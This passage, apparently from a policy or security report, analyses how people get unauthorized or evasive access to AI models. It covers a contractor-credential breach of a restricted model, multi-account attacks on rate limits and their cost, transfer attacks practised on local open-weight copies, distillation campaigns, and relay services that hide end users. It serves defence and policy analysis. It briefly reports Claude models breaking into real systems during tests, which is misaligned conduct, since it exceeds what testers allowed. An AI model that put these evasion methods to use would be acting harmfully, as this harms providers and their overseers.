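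Later accounts differ on points that affect the diagnosis. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to compromised credentials, which suggests that someone stole them. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the credentials of a member who was a contractor. Bloomberg reports that the contractor belonged to the group and used access that a company had legitimately given them. Tom's Hardware describes the other users as the worker's colleagues, whereas Bloomberg describes them as members of the Discord channel.

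Accounts also differ on what the group guessed. The Next Web reports that it was the model's web address. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, thought the group had got in "by just changing a model name". Bloomberg's phrase, the model's "online location", could mean either. Kyars (2026), a commentator who compared the public reports, found no credible source that disclosed the address or name.

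Kyars argues that the real fault was in authorization, which seems to have been tied too loosely to the vendor's environment or evaluation account, so anyone who already had that access needed only the model's address. He does not blame the guessable name, since many internal names are guessable.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the most convincing explanation is a failure of authorization. The contractor had a genuine credential, so the servers correctly accepted it and linked it to the vendor's account. They should then have checked whether that account, and that person, was allowed to use Mythos, and refused the request. A secret address is no substitute for this check, because dozens of organizations had to know how to reach the model, and each would have the details in its software and logs.

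Whether Anthropic or the vendor should have refused the request depends on whether Anthropic had approved the vendor to use Mythos, which is not public. If it had not, Anthropic's own check on the account should have stopped the request, and a list of permitted models would have done this from the first day. If Anthropic had approved the vendor to evaluate Mythos, but not this contractor, the vendor's environment should have limited access to approved workers. The Next Web leans towards holding the vendor responsible, describing a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of an outside company with access. Kyars's explanation fits both possibilities.

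It is unclear from the reports how the other members of the group connected. If they sent requests through the contractor's account, authentication failed too, because it could not tell the contractor from a friend using the same login.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports his reasoning that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each new company made it more likely that the wrong person would get in. This is a sensible general point about restricted releases, but Bloomberg reported that the contractor's access came from evaluation work, not from a job at one of the companies approved to use Mythos for defence. A shorter list of partners would therefore not have helped. Lindner also said, without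 offering evidence, that if a Discord group had got in, China already had too.

A security practitioner quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". The comment is fair, because companies have long had trouble with contractors whose permissions are too broad, and none of the steps Bloomberg describes needed an AI model or a new technique.

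The delay in noticing is harder to excuse. If the group began on April 7, it had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it still had access then. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it may have learned of the problem from outside. A filter looking for cyberattacks would not have flagged the group for building simple websites. But Mythos had so few approved users that Anthropic could have compared the accounts in its logs with the list of approved ones, without reading any prompts. This would have exposed a vendor account that was not approved to use Mythos. If the vendor was approved, only the vendor's own records of individual workers could have shown the problem.

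The investigation was still open on April 22, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have published a result since, or to have said publicly whether the vendor had permission to use Mythos or whether the group has lost its access. In August it announced security changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but different incidents prompted them. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, three times because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment.

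## Why almost anyone can become an authorized user of a public model

An attacker who wants to use Claude can open an account like any other customer, without stealing the insurer's key or finding a bug in a gateway.

"Publicly available" can describe three arrangements, and how much access control can help depends on which one applies. People may be able to use the model without logging in, as with the insurer's website chatbot. The model may require an account that almost anyone can open, as Claude does. Or its developer may publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it.

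### No login, open sign-up and open weights

Without a login, the insurer can identify visitors only roughly, by signs such as a network address. A whole office may share one address, and one attacker may have thousands, so the insurer can't ban anyone for long and has to rely mainly on capping the chatbot's total use.

With open sign-up, the provider can count an account's requests, close the account, and give new accounts less access than established ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such restriction, introduced with the Fable 5.1 model. New API accounts can no longer change the instructions, tools or earlier messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because attackers had used such changes to make the model reveal that reasoning.

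The provider can also withhold a model from the public. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy the abilities of its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, although labs had repeatedly targeted its public ones. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since a Discord group had apparently used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the press reported it.

Users can run an open-weight model without going through a provider. An insurer that hosts a copy can require a key for it, but anyone the insurer turns away can download another copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee adds that users can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.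 The report argues against American dependence on Chinese technology, but these points apply to open weights from any country.

Open weights also limit how long a restriction on a closed model stays useful. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the restriction delayed public access to that one skill by about five months.

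### Practising on a local copy

An attacker can also prepare an attack on a closed model by downloading an open-weight model that resembles it and practising on that, with no rate limit and no risk of being banned. With the weights, they can calculate how a change to the input affects the output instead of guessing from the model's answers. OWASP estimates that full knowledge of a model typically cuts the number of queries needed to fool it by a factor of ten.

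A transfer attack needs no practice queries on the target, but the attacker still has to send the finished attack, which may not work on the new model. OWASP's figure of zero queries on the target is therefore right only for the practice queries. Suppose 2% of the attacks that succeed on the local copy also succeed on the target. The attacker would need about 50 attempts on average, which takes less than an hour from one account at one request a minute. A limit meant to spread 10,000 queries over a week would therefore do little to stop the attack. The provider's best chance is to notice dozens of failed attacks from one account and close the account before one succeeds.

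Companies that fine-tune an open-weight model are especially exposed. If the insurer built its fraud model that way, an attacker who learns which base model it used can download that model, which is closely related to the target.

Transfer doesn't help someone who wants to train a model on Claude's answers. They need answers from Claude itself, usually a great many, so the number of requests each account can make matters much more for this attack.

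### What each sign-up check costs

Providers keep sign-up easy because every extra step loses customers. Suppose 100,000 people would sign up in a month and spend $20 each. A new check that puts off 5% of them costs the provider $100,000 in sales that month. The check mostly puts off people who were only mildly interested, not determined attackers.

Some providers give new users free credit, which can make it profitable to open many accounts. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied how people in China get access to American models, reports that Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of credit. An attacker who can open an account for $1 therefore gets $4 more in usage than they spent. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), fraudsters setting up accounts also exploited special programmes, most often those for education,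 security research and start-ups. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

The table compares the burden of the usual checks on an honest user, who goes through them once, with the burden on someone who wants many accounts. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

| Check | Honest user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A minute | Almost nothing, with disposable addresses |
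| Phone number | A minute and some privacy | The price of a temporary number for each account |
| Payment card | A few minutes; shuts out people without an accepted card | A virtual or stolen card for each account |
| CAPTCHA | Some annoyance; harder for people with poor eyesight | A small fee for a person or program to solve it |
| Location | Nothing in a supported country; shuts out everyone elsewhere | A connection through a supported country |

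Qian found that each check Anthropic added had created a market for getting around it, with separate businesses selling phone numbers, cards and ready-made accounts. She mentions in her acknowledgements that she uses Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore and has never had to prove her identity. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and she suspects that other people connecting the same way contributed to this.

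Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic cannot tell who owns a company from its network address, so it has to rely on what customers declare or on its own investigations.

A check strict enough to stop every determined person would probably stop most other people too. US export controls covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the government had lifted them by the end of the month. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese labs from copying the models, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using them.

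Checks that take little money or effort to pass are still worth having, because an attacker has to pass them again for every account. Whether the total burden is significant depends on how many accounts the attack needs.

### How extra accounts defeat a rate limit

Suppose an attack needs *Q* requests, the provider allows each account *r* requests a minute, and the attacker divides the work equally among *k* accounts. Together the accounts can send *rk* requests a minute, so the attack takes

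time = *Q* / (*rk*) minutes

At one request a minute per account, OWASP's attack of 10,000 requests takes about 167 hours from one account and 100 minutes from 100 accounts. This assumes the requests can run in parallel, as they can when an attacker is collecting answers to a fixed list of questions. Extra accounts help less when each question depends on the previous answer.

A cap on total requests from all users sets a minimum time for the attack, however many accounts the attacker has. If the cap is *R* requests a minute and honest users make *H*, the attacker can get at most *R* − *H*, so an attack that needs *Q* requests takes at least *Q*/(*R* − *H*) minutes. The insurer's chatbot receives about 14 requests a minute. With a cap of 18, the attacker can get only four a minute, so 10,000 requests take about 42 hours, and a fifth account doesn't shorten that time.

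But a tight cap turns away honest users on busy days, and an attacker can deliberately shut them out by filling it. It also doesn't suit a large provider, because ordinary fluctuations among millions of customers require so much spare capacity that even a big attack can fit within it.

The provider can also try to make the attack too expensive. Say each account costs the attacker *c* to open and lasts for *m* requests before the provider bans it, and each request costs *p*. The attacker needs *Q*/*m* accounts, so the total cost is

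cost = *Q*(*p* + *c*/*m*)

If success is worth *V* to the attacker, the attack loses money once *c* is greater than *m*(*V*/*Q* − *p*). Suppose an attack takes 10,000 requests at one cent each, and success is worth $500. If the provider bans accounts after 100 requests, the attack loses money once an account costs more than $4. If accounts last for 1,000 requests, the threshold is $40.

Catching accounts ten times sooner therefore deters this attacker as much as making them ten times more expensive, and it adds nothing to the sign-up form. However, faster bans may also catch more innocent customers. Stolen cards are such a problem because they bring *p* in the formula close to zero for the attacker, which leaves the cost of accounts as the only deterrent.

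### The distillation campaigns

The best public evidence of what attackers do with many accounts comes from distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said Claude had answered more than 16 million requests from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used relay services, which forward customers' requests through accounts the services control.

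| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
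| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Some of their prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces step-by-step examples for training. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

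Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had corroborated some of them. A link to particular employees is much stronger evidence than a network address, which many customers of a relay service may share. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips, which it argued for in the same announcement. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

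Less than 1% of the exchanges were attributed to DeepSeek, so the Claude figures alone are weak evidence of how much distillation helped that company. OpenAI had made a separate accusation against DeepSeek the same month, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic later disclosed larger campaigns. In a letter to US lawmakers dated June 10 and seen by Reuters (2026), it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of carrying out 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese labs since its first announcement, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

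Several of these disclosures include enough detail to work out how hard each account was working.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Under 860 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
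| Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

None of these averages reaches one request a minute (1,440 a day), while the lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 a minute. The accounts were probably busier than the averages while they lasted, because Anthropic kept banning them and new ones replaced them. Relay accounts may also have carried other customers' requests. Even so, the labs were so far below the usual limits that cutting the limits a hundredfold would probably have inconvenienced ordinary businesses more than Alibaba.

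The cost of accounts doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle either. In the February campaigns, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so an account that cost $1 would have added about 0.15 cents to each exchange. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Qian argues that Anthropic and the US government are both wrong to see these networks as something the labs designed for distillation. She says most of the demand comes from students, programmers and hobbyists who want a good model at a low price. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports her, because one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The labs are harder to stop because the accounts would exist without them.

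### The White House memo and later responses

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memo about these campaigns. In it, the office accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the government committed in the memo to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold the foreign organizations accountable.

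Uren was unimpressed by a promise to explore measures rather than take any. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more hopeful, because the government can bargain with a threat it can still withhold. It also notes that the companies are unsure how much they may tell each other about fraudulent accounts without breaking competition law. Sharing this information matters because an attacker can move between providers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

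In China, a Fudan University analysis (2026) treats the memo as a new round of technology controls prompted by American unease about Chinese progress.

How much the labs gained is still in dispute. Even according to the memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Anthropic replies that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than the labs collected were enough to improve a model significantly. Both claims can be true, since a copy may fall short of Claude and still be much better than the lab's previous model.

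In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies value distillation but don't show how their models would have turned out without it. Some of the advisory's details also look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

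The most contested accusation is that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made it in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The three agencies repeated the accusation in September. In its report that month, Anthropic accused Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges, but its account of the campaign mentions Opus models and not Fable.

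Congress has been slower to act. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April, would require the government to publish a list of the companies responsible, identify those that supply them with fraudulent accounts, and allow sanctions. A House committee approved the bill within a week. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November. Republican congressman Mike Lawler told Fortune (2026) that existing export controls also leave a loophole for cloud access, which a separate bill of his would close.

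The administration could already put the labs on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. According to Uren, it planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies in June, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, it had not listed anyone over distillation. Listing might deter a company like Alibaba, which has American investors and a US business to lose, but it would not by itself stop a lab from using Claude. Zhipu is already on the list, and it reached the model through 273 accounts in other names.

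## Resale of access through relay services

A programmer in Shanghai can use Claude without opening an account with Anthropic. She pays a relay service, which sends her requests through a pool of accounts it controls. In China these services are called transfer stations.

A customer pays the relay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, receives a key from it, and sets their coding tool to contact the relay instead of Anthropic. When the customer sends a request, the relay checks the key, picks an account from its pool and replaces the customer's credential with that account's. Anthropic's servers authenticate the account, confirm that it may use the model and return an answer. The relay passes the answer to the customer and deducts the price from their balance. Qian points out that the customer therefore doesn't need a foreign payment card or a connection that disguises their location.

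Every check in this exchange works. The relay authenticates Lin, and Anthropic authenticates the relay's account, but Anthropic never learns that Lin exists.

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found that almost every relay he examined ran on One API or New API, open-source gateways that many companies use to share their own model accounts among staff. Lenhard, a software engineer, considers a gateway illegitimate when its operator fills it with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and sells the access against the providers' terms.

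### Relays and legitimate aggregators

OpenRouter also forwards customers' requests to many companies' models from one address. But according to Qian, legitimate aggregators like OpenRouter charge standard rates under open agreements, while relays exist to get round the providers' rules. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls relays "shadow APIs" and lists several ways to tell them from documented channels.

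| | Documented channel | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Published | Undisclosed |
| Credentials | The customer's own | The relay's |
| Operator | A company that anyone can look up | Typically an individual |
| Regions | Only those the provider allows | Any, including those the provider excludes |
| Payment | Company invoice | Often a personal payment account |

Anthropic knows who the insurer is, has a contract with it and can ask it to deal with a policyholder who misuses the chatbot. With a relay, Anthropic usually has nobody to ask. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified. Hiding the end user is not decisive, because Anthropic can't see the insurer's policyholders any more than it can see Lin. Whose credentials a service uses also matters less than the table suggests, because an aggregator with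 an agreement could reasonably use its own.

Relays also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian reports that operators of small relays mostly escape punishment but that running a large one is riskier, which may help explain why there are so many small ones.

### The supply chain

Qian and Lenhard describe much the same market. At the top, account merchants register accounts in bulk, and card merchants sell virtual payment cards designed to pass American and European billing checks. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, or identities that are faked or borrowed from real people. Qian also describes specialists who study Anthropic's software to find out when its detection methods have changed.

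The next layer is the account pool. Its operator combines dozens or hundreds of accounts, keeps each within its rate limits and switches to another when the provider closes one. Some pools also contain accounts for consumer products built on the models. Pools can include stolen keys too, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for them. Lenhard adds that operators can send traffic through any support chatbot that lacks strict limits, so the insurer's website could end up supplying a pool with model access.

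The relay buys capacity from a pool and resells it with Chinese-language billing and customer support. Its customers include individual programmers, start-ups, smaller resellers and some companies doing distillation. Many operators run both a pool and a relay, but Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, another can connect the same suppliers and customers within hours.

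Both accounts rely heavily on what people in the trade say. Qian drew on informal conversations and desk research. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese forum thread. One anonymous poster there put the distillation business at several billion yuan, and nobody seems to have checked that figure.

There is better evidence that the market is large. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Team Cymru that confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. One seller may run many servers, so there may be fewer sellers than these counts suggest. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a model provider could not block most of them by blocking one hosting company.

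Nearly all of that first group ran one of two related programs other than One API and New API. Lenhard and Team Cymru may each have found mainly the kind of relay their methods could detect, in which case both missed some.

Resellers also operate fairly openly. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month, according to a passage quoted on skybrian-links. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

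### What relays charge

Relay prices are easy to misread because sellers often quote yuan for each dollar of official usage. One package in Lenhard's article offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of credit. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly two US cents, so $1 buys about $55 of usage. The article misstates the price as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would make the relay nearly eight times as expensive as Anthropic.

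The table puts the main published prices in the same unit.

| Source | Price quoted | US cents per dollar of official usage |
|---|---|---|
| Qian, usual price | 1 yuan per dollar | About 14 |
| Lenhard, sample package | 425 yuan for $3,333 | About 2 |
| Lenhard, ten cheapest relays | Median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8% | About 2 to 6 |
| Okta, one relay | 5 to 15% of the official price | 5 to 15 |

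Lenhard's ten are the cheapest of the 49 he lists, so they don't represent the whole market. Of the 20 relays studied in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), ten advertised the official price or more. Their customers presumably wanted a model they couldn't buy directly, or an easier way to pay.

### Where the discount comes from

Free credit is the easiest source to check. Okta's *free tokens for sale* examines an 881-user relay whose operators openly said they bought accounts containing the $100 credit Amazon gives new cloud customers. If they charge 10% of the official price, they earn $10 from each account's credit, so they profit if the account costs them less than that. A second relay apparently used start-up credit, which can total tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

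Relays that divide one subscription among several customers exploit the difference between subscription and API prices. Anthropic sells a plan for $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. A relay that charges 14 cents for each dollar of usage at API prices breaks even on this plan once its customers have used about $1,430 worth in a month. Qian also lists the resale of other people's unused quota and the misuse of corporate and educational discounts.

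These methods do not easily explain the lowest prices. A relay that charges two cents per dollar of usage earns only $2 from Amazon's $100 credit and 10 cents from the $5 that Anthropic gives new API accounts. To break even on the $200 subscription, it must sell $10,000 of usage a month. A relay with prices this low needs either extremely cheap accounts or another source of income.

Some relay operators cut their costs through fraud. They may pay with stolen cards, or pay with their own cards, use the service, and then get the card company to reverse the charge. Either way, the usage costs them almost nothing, and the provider or the card's owner bears the loss. Qian could not verify how much of the market depends on stolen cards.

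A relay can also make money by selling its customers' prompts and the model's answers. Records from coding agents are especially valuable as training data because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that a person has checked. Qian reports that several Chinese developers regard cheap access as a way to attract customers and the logs as the real source of profit. But she says nobody has verified whether relays systematically collect and sell these logs, or to whom. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarizes her article without this qualification. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear origin, which is consistent with such a trade but could have other explanations.

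Finally, the discount may be smaller than it looks. *What the Middleman Delivers* found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Suppose Lin sends a 500-token letter through a relay that charges a tenth of the official price per token. With 4,200 extra tokens, the relay bills her for 4,700, and she pays 94% of what Anthropic would have charged for the input. With 60,000 extra, she pays about 12 times what Anthropic would have charged. The extra tokens would matter much less in a long coding session.

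Some of the overcharging may be accidental. Providers usually charge less for text that an account has sent recently, because their servers have kept the results of processing it. When a relay moves Lin to another account in the middle of a conversation, she loses the discount. Qian says this is hard to distinguish from deliberate padding.

### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A relay can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one a customer requests. When Lin asks for Claude Opus, the relay could send her request to a smaller Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model and label the answer as Opus's. She would probably notice only on difficult tasks, and even then she could not prove the substitution.

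*Real Money, Fake Models* is the most thorough investigation of relay services. Zhang and colleagues first examined the published code for papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one relay. They then searched other code for the same addresses and identified 17 relays used in 187 research papers.

They then tested three of the 17, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. The results on substitution come only from those three and cover September to December 2025, although Qian and Tom's Hardware describe all 17 as audited.

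In the main test, fingerprinting, the researchers sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions, converted the answers into numbers and identified which known model's answers were closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

| Model advertised | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
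| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another version of DeepSeek | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would be expected to fail by chance. But the trial used only six simple set-ups, and some of the matches outside the trial are odd. A relay has no financial reason to replace GPT-5-mini with the more expensive GPT-5, or GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. Two GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprints show that something was wrong with these endpoints but may not correctly identify the model behind them.

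The evidence against one relay selling GPT-4o-mini is stronger. Its fingerprint matched Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics test. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored almost as well as the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions (42.93% against 44.61%) but much worse on mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%). A customer who tested the relay only on the science questions would have noticed little difference.

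A second test, model equality testing, uses statistics to check whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. It doesn't require a list of suspected substitute models, but it missed about 19% of substitutions in the controlled trial, compared with 5% for fingerprinting. Its results broadly supported those from fingerprinting.

In the audit's best-known result, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on questions from the US medical licensing exam through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three relays. All three relay endpoints passed the fingerprint test as Gemini-2.5-flash, although other writers often cite the gap as proof that the relays substituted another model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning turned down or off to save money. This is plausible, but the equality test found no difference between the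 relays and Google on the mathematics questions, where reduced reasoning should also affect the answers.

The three relays' medical answers agreed with Google's at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The audit does not establish why. All three may have bought from the same pool, which would fit Lenhard's description of the market.

A relay's results can change over time, so one that passes today may fail next month. *What the Middleman Delivers* tested its relays twice, and 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a warning between the two rounds.

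A dishonest intermediary can also attack its customers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers, services that sit between a program and a model. Nine of the routers inserted malicious commands into answers, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. If a customer's coding agent runs commands without asking for approval, an inserted command could give an attacker control of the customer's computer.

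### What the provider can no longer see

Access control is meant to tie each request to someone the provider can limit, investigate and exclude. A relay breaks that link by sending many customers' requests through its own accounts. Suppose a relay has 50 accounts and 1,000 customers, and one customer uses it to attack Claude with 10,000 queries. If the relay spreads the queries evenly across its accounts, none of which the attacker had to open, each account sends 200 of them, mixed with other customers' requests.

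Anthropic may still notice harmful requests and ban the account that sent them. The relay then moves the attacker to another account, along with the harmless customers who were using the banned one. The relay loses the price of an account, but the ban has almost no effect on the attacker.

Investigators can't trace a request much further than the relay. The network address belongs to the relay's server, the phone number came from a merchant, and the payment card may be a stranger's. Only the relay's own records connect the request to a customer, and the operator has good reason to keep them private. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a related business that also keeps investigators from tracing the customer. It takes cryptocurrency without checking identities and puts money into a provider account on the attacker's behalf.

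If a relay actually forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model, so the model can refuse and Anthropic's filters can block the answer. Qian's further claim that providers do not control inference for people who use relays is therefore overstated. But Anthropic can no longer connect that request to the same person's other requests, which matters most for an attack made of many steps that each look innocent. Qian accepts that Anthropic's analysis of patterns across accounts has caught cruder schemes, such as a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, but she expects it to do worse against someone who deliberately divides a dangerous project among several relay accounts.

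Anthropic can often identify a relay, even if it cannot identify the customers, because hundreds of programmers sharing an account do not behave like one programmer. But finding a relay does not reveal what its customers are doing. Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and receive only 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not see the prompts and so could not confirm distillation. The pattern fits ordinary coding agents at least as well, since they send large amounts of code with each question and often get a short answer.

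### Does blocking make access more expensive?

Qian argues that blocking raises the cost of access, even though it rarely stops determined users. But at relay prices, Lin pays less than an American customer does, which makes the higher cost look doubtful. Relays could hardly sell usage for 2 to 15 cents on the dollar if Anthropic's controls added much to their costs.

Using a relay also carries risks for Lin, who gives a stranger her code, may not be getting Claude, and could lose her balance if the relay disappears. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the 17 relays they identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, but they do not know why. These risks are tolerable for someone who wants help with a hobby project, but more serious for a lab that needs millions of genuine answers from one particular model. Dishonest relays may therefore help Anthropic by deterring some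 of these labs.

Blocking users can also make their requests harder to attribute. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a disguised connection, a foreign phone number and an international card. Anthropic often bans users who take the same precautions, and relays offer them more stable access. If a person has her own account, Anthropic can monitor and limit it, even if her address is false. Once she moves to a relay, her requests are mixed with those of its other customers.

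Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman said in the same article that the company uses a changing set of detection systems, including identity checks, and has worked to disrupt relay networks. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) says the company stepped up detection in July 2026 after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic was closing accounts worldwide. A large company with a foreign subsidiary doesn't need a relay, so shutting down relays would not affect access through subsidiaries.

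Outside companies also help counter relays. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it had found. Okta reported one relay to Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, and Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site. As of mid-July, Cloudflare had declined to act against another address the same relay used.

Okta also recommends requiring a passkey to open an account, and says it has never seen one used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because few services require passkeys. Okta, which sells passkey software, admits that they will not stop a determined person. It also suggests replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens, which works against people who steal keys but much less well against relays, because a relay that controls an account can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

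A more promising approach may be to make fake accounts less profitable, so that providers would not need to catch every one. The relay that ran on Amazon's credit could afford to pay only $5 to $15 for an account with $100 of credit. It would probably go out of business if the sign-up process added $15 to the cost of each fake account, or if the credit were $10 instead of $100. This approach would do little against relays that use stolen cards, and smaller credits would also disappoint honest new customers.

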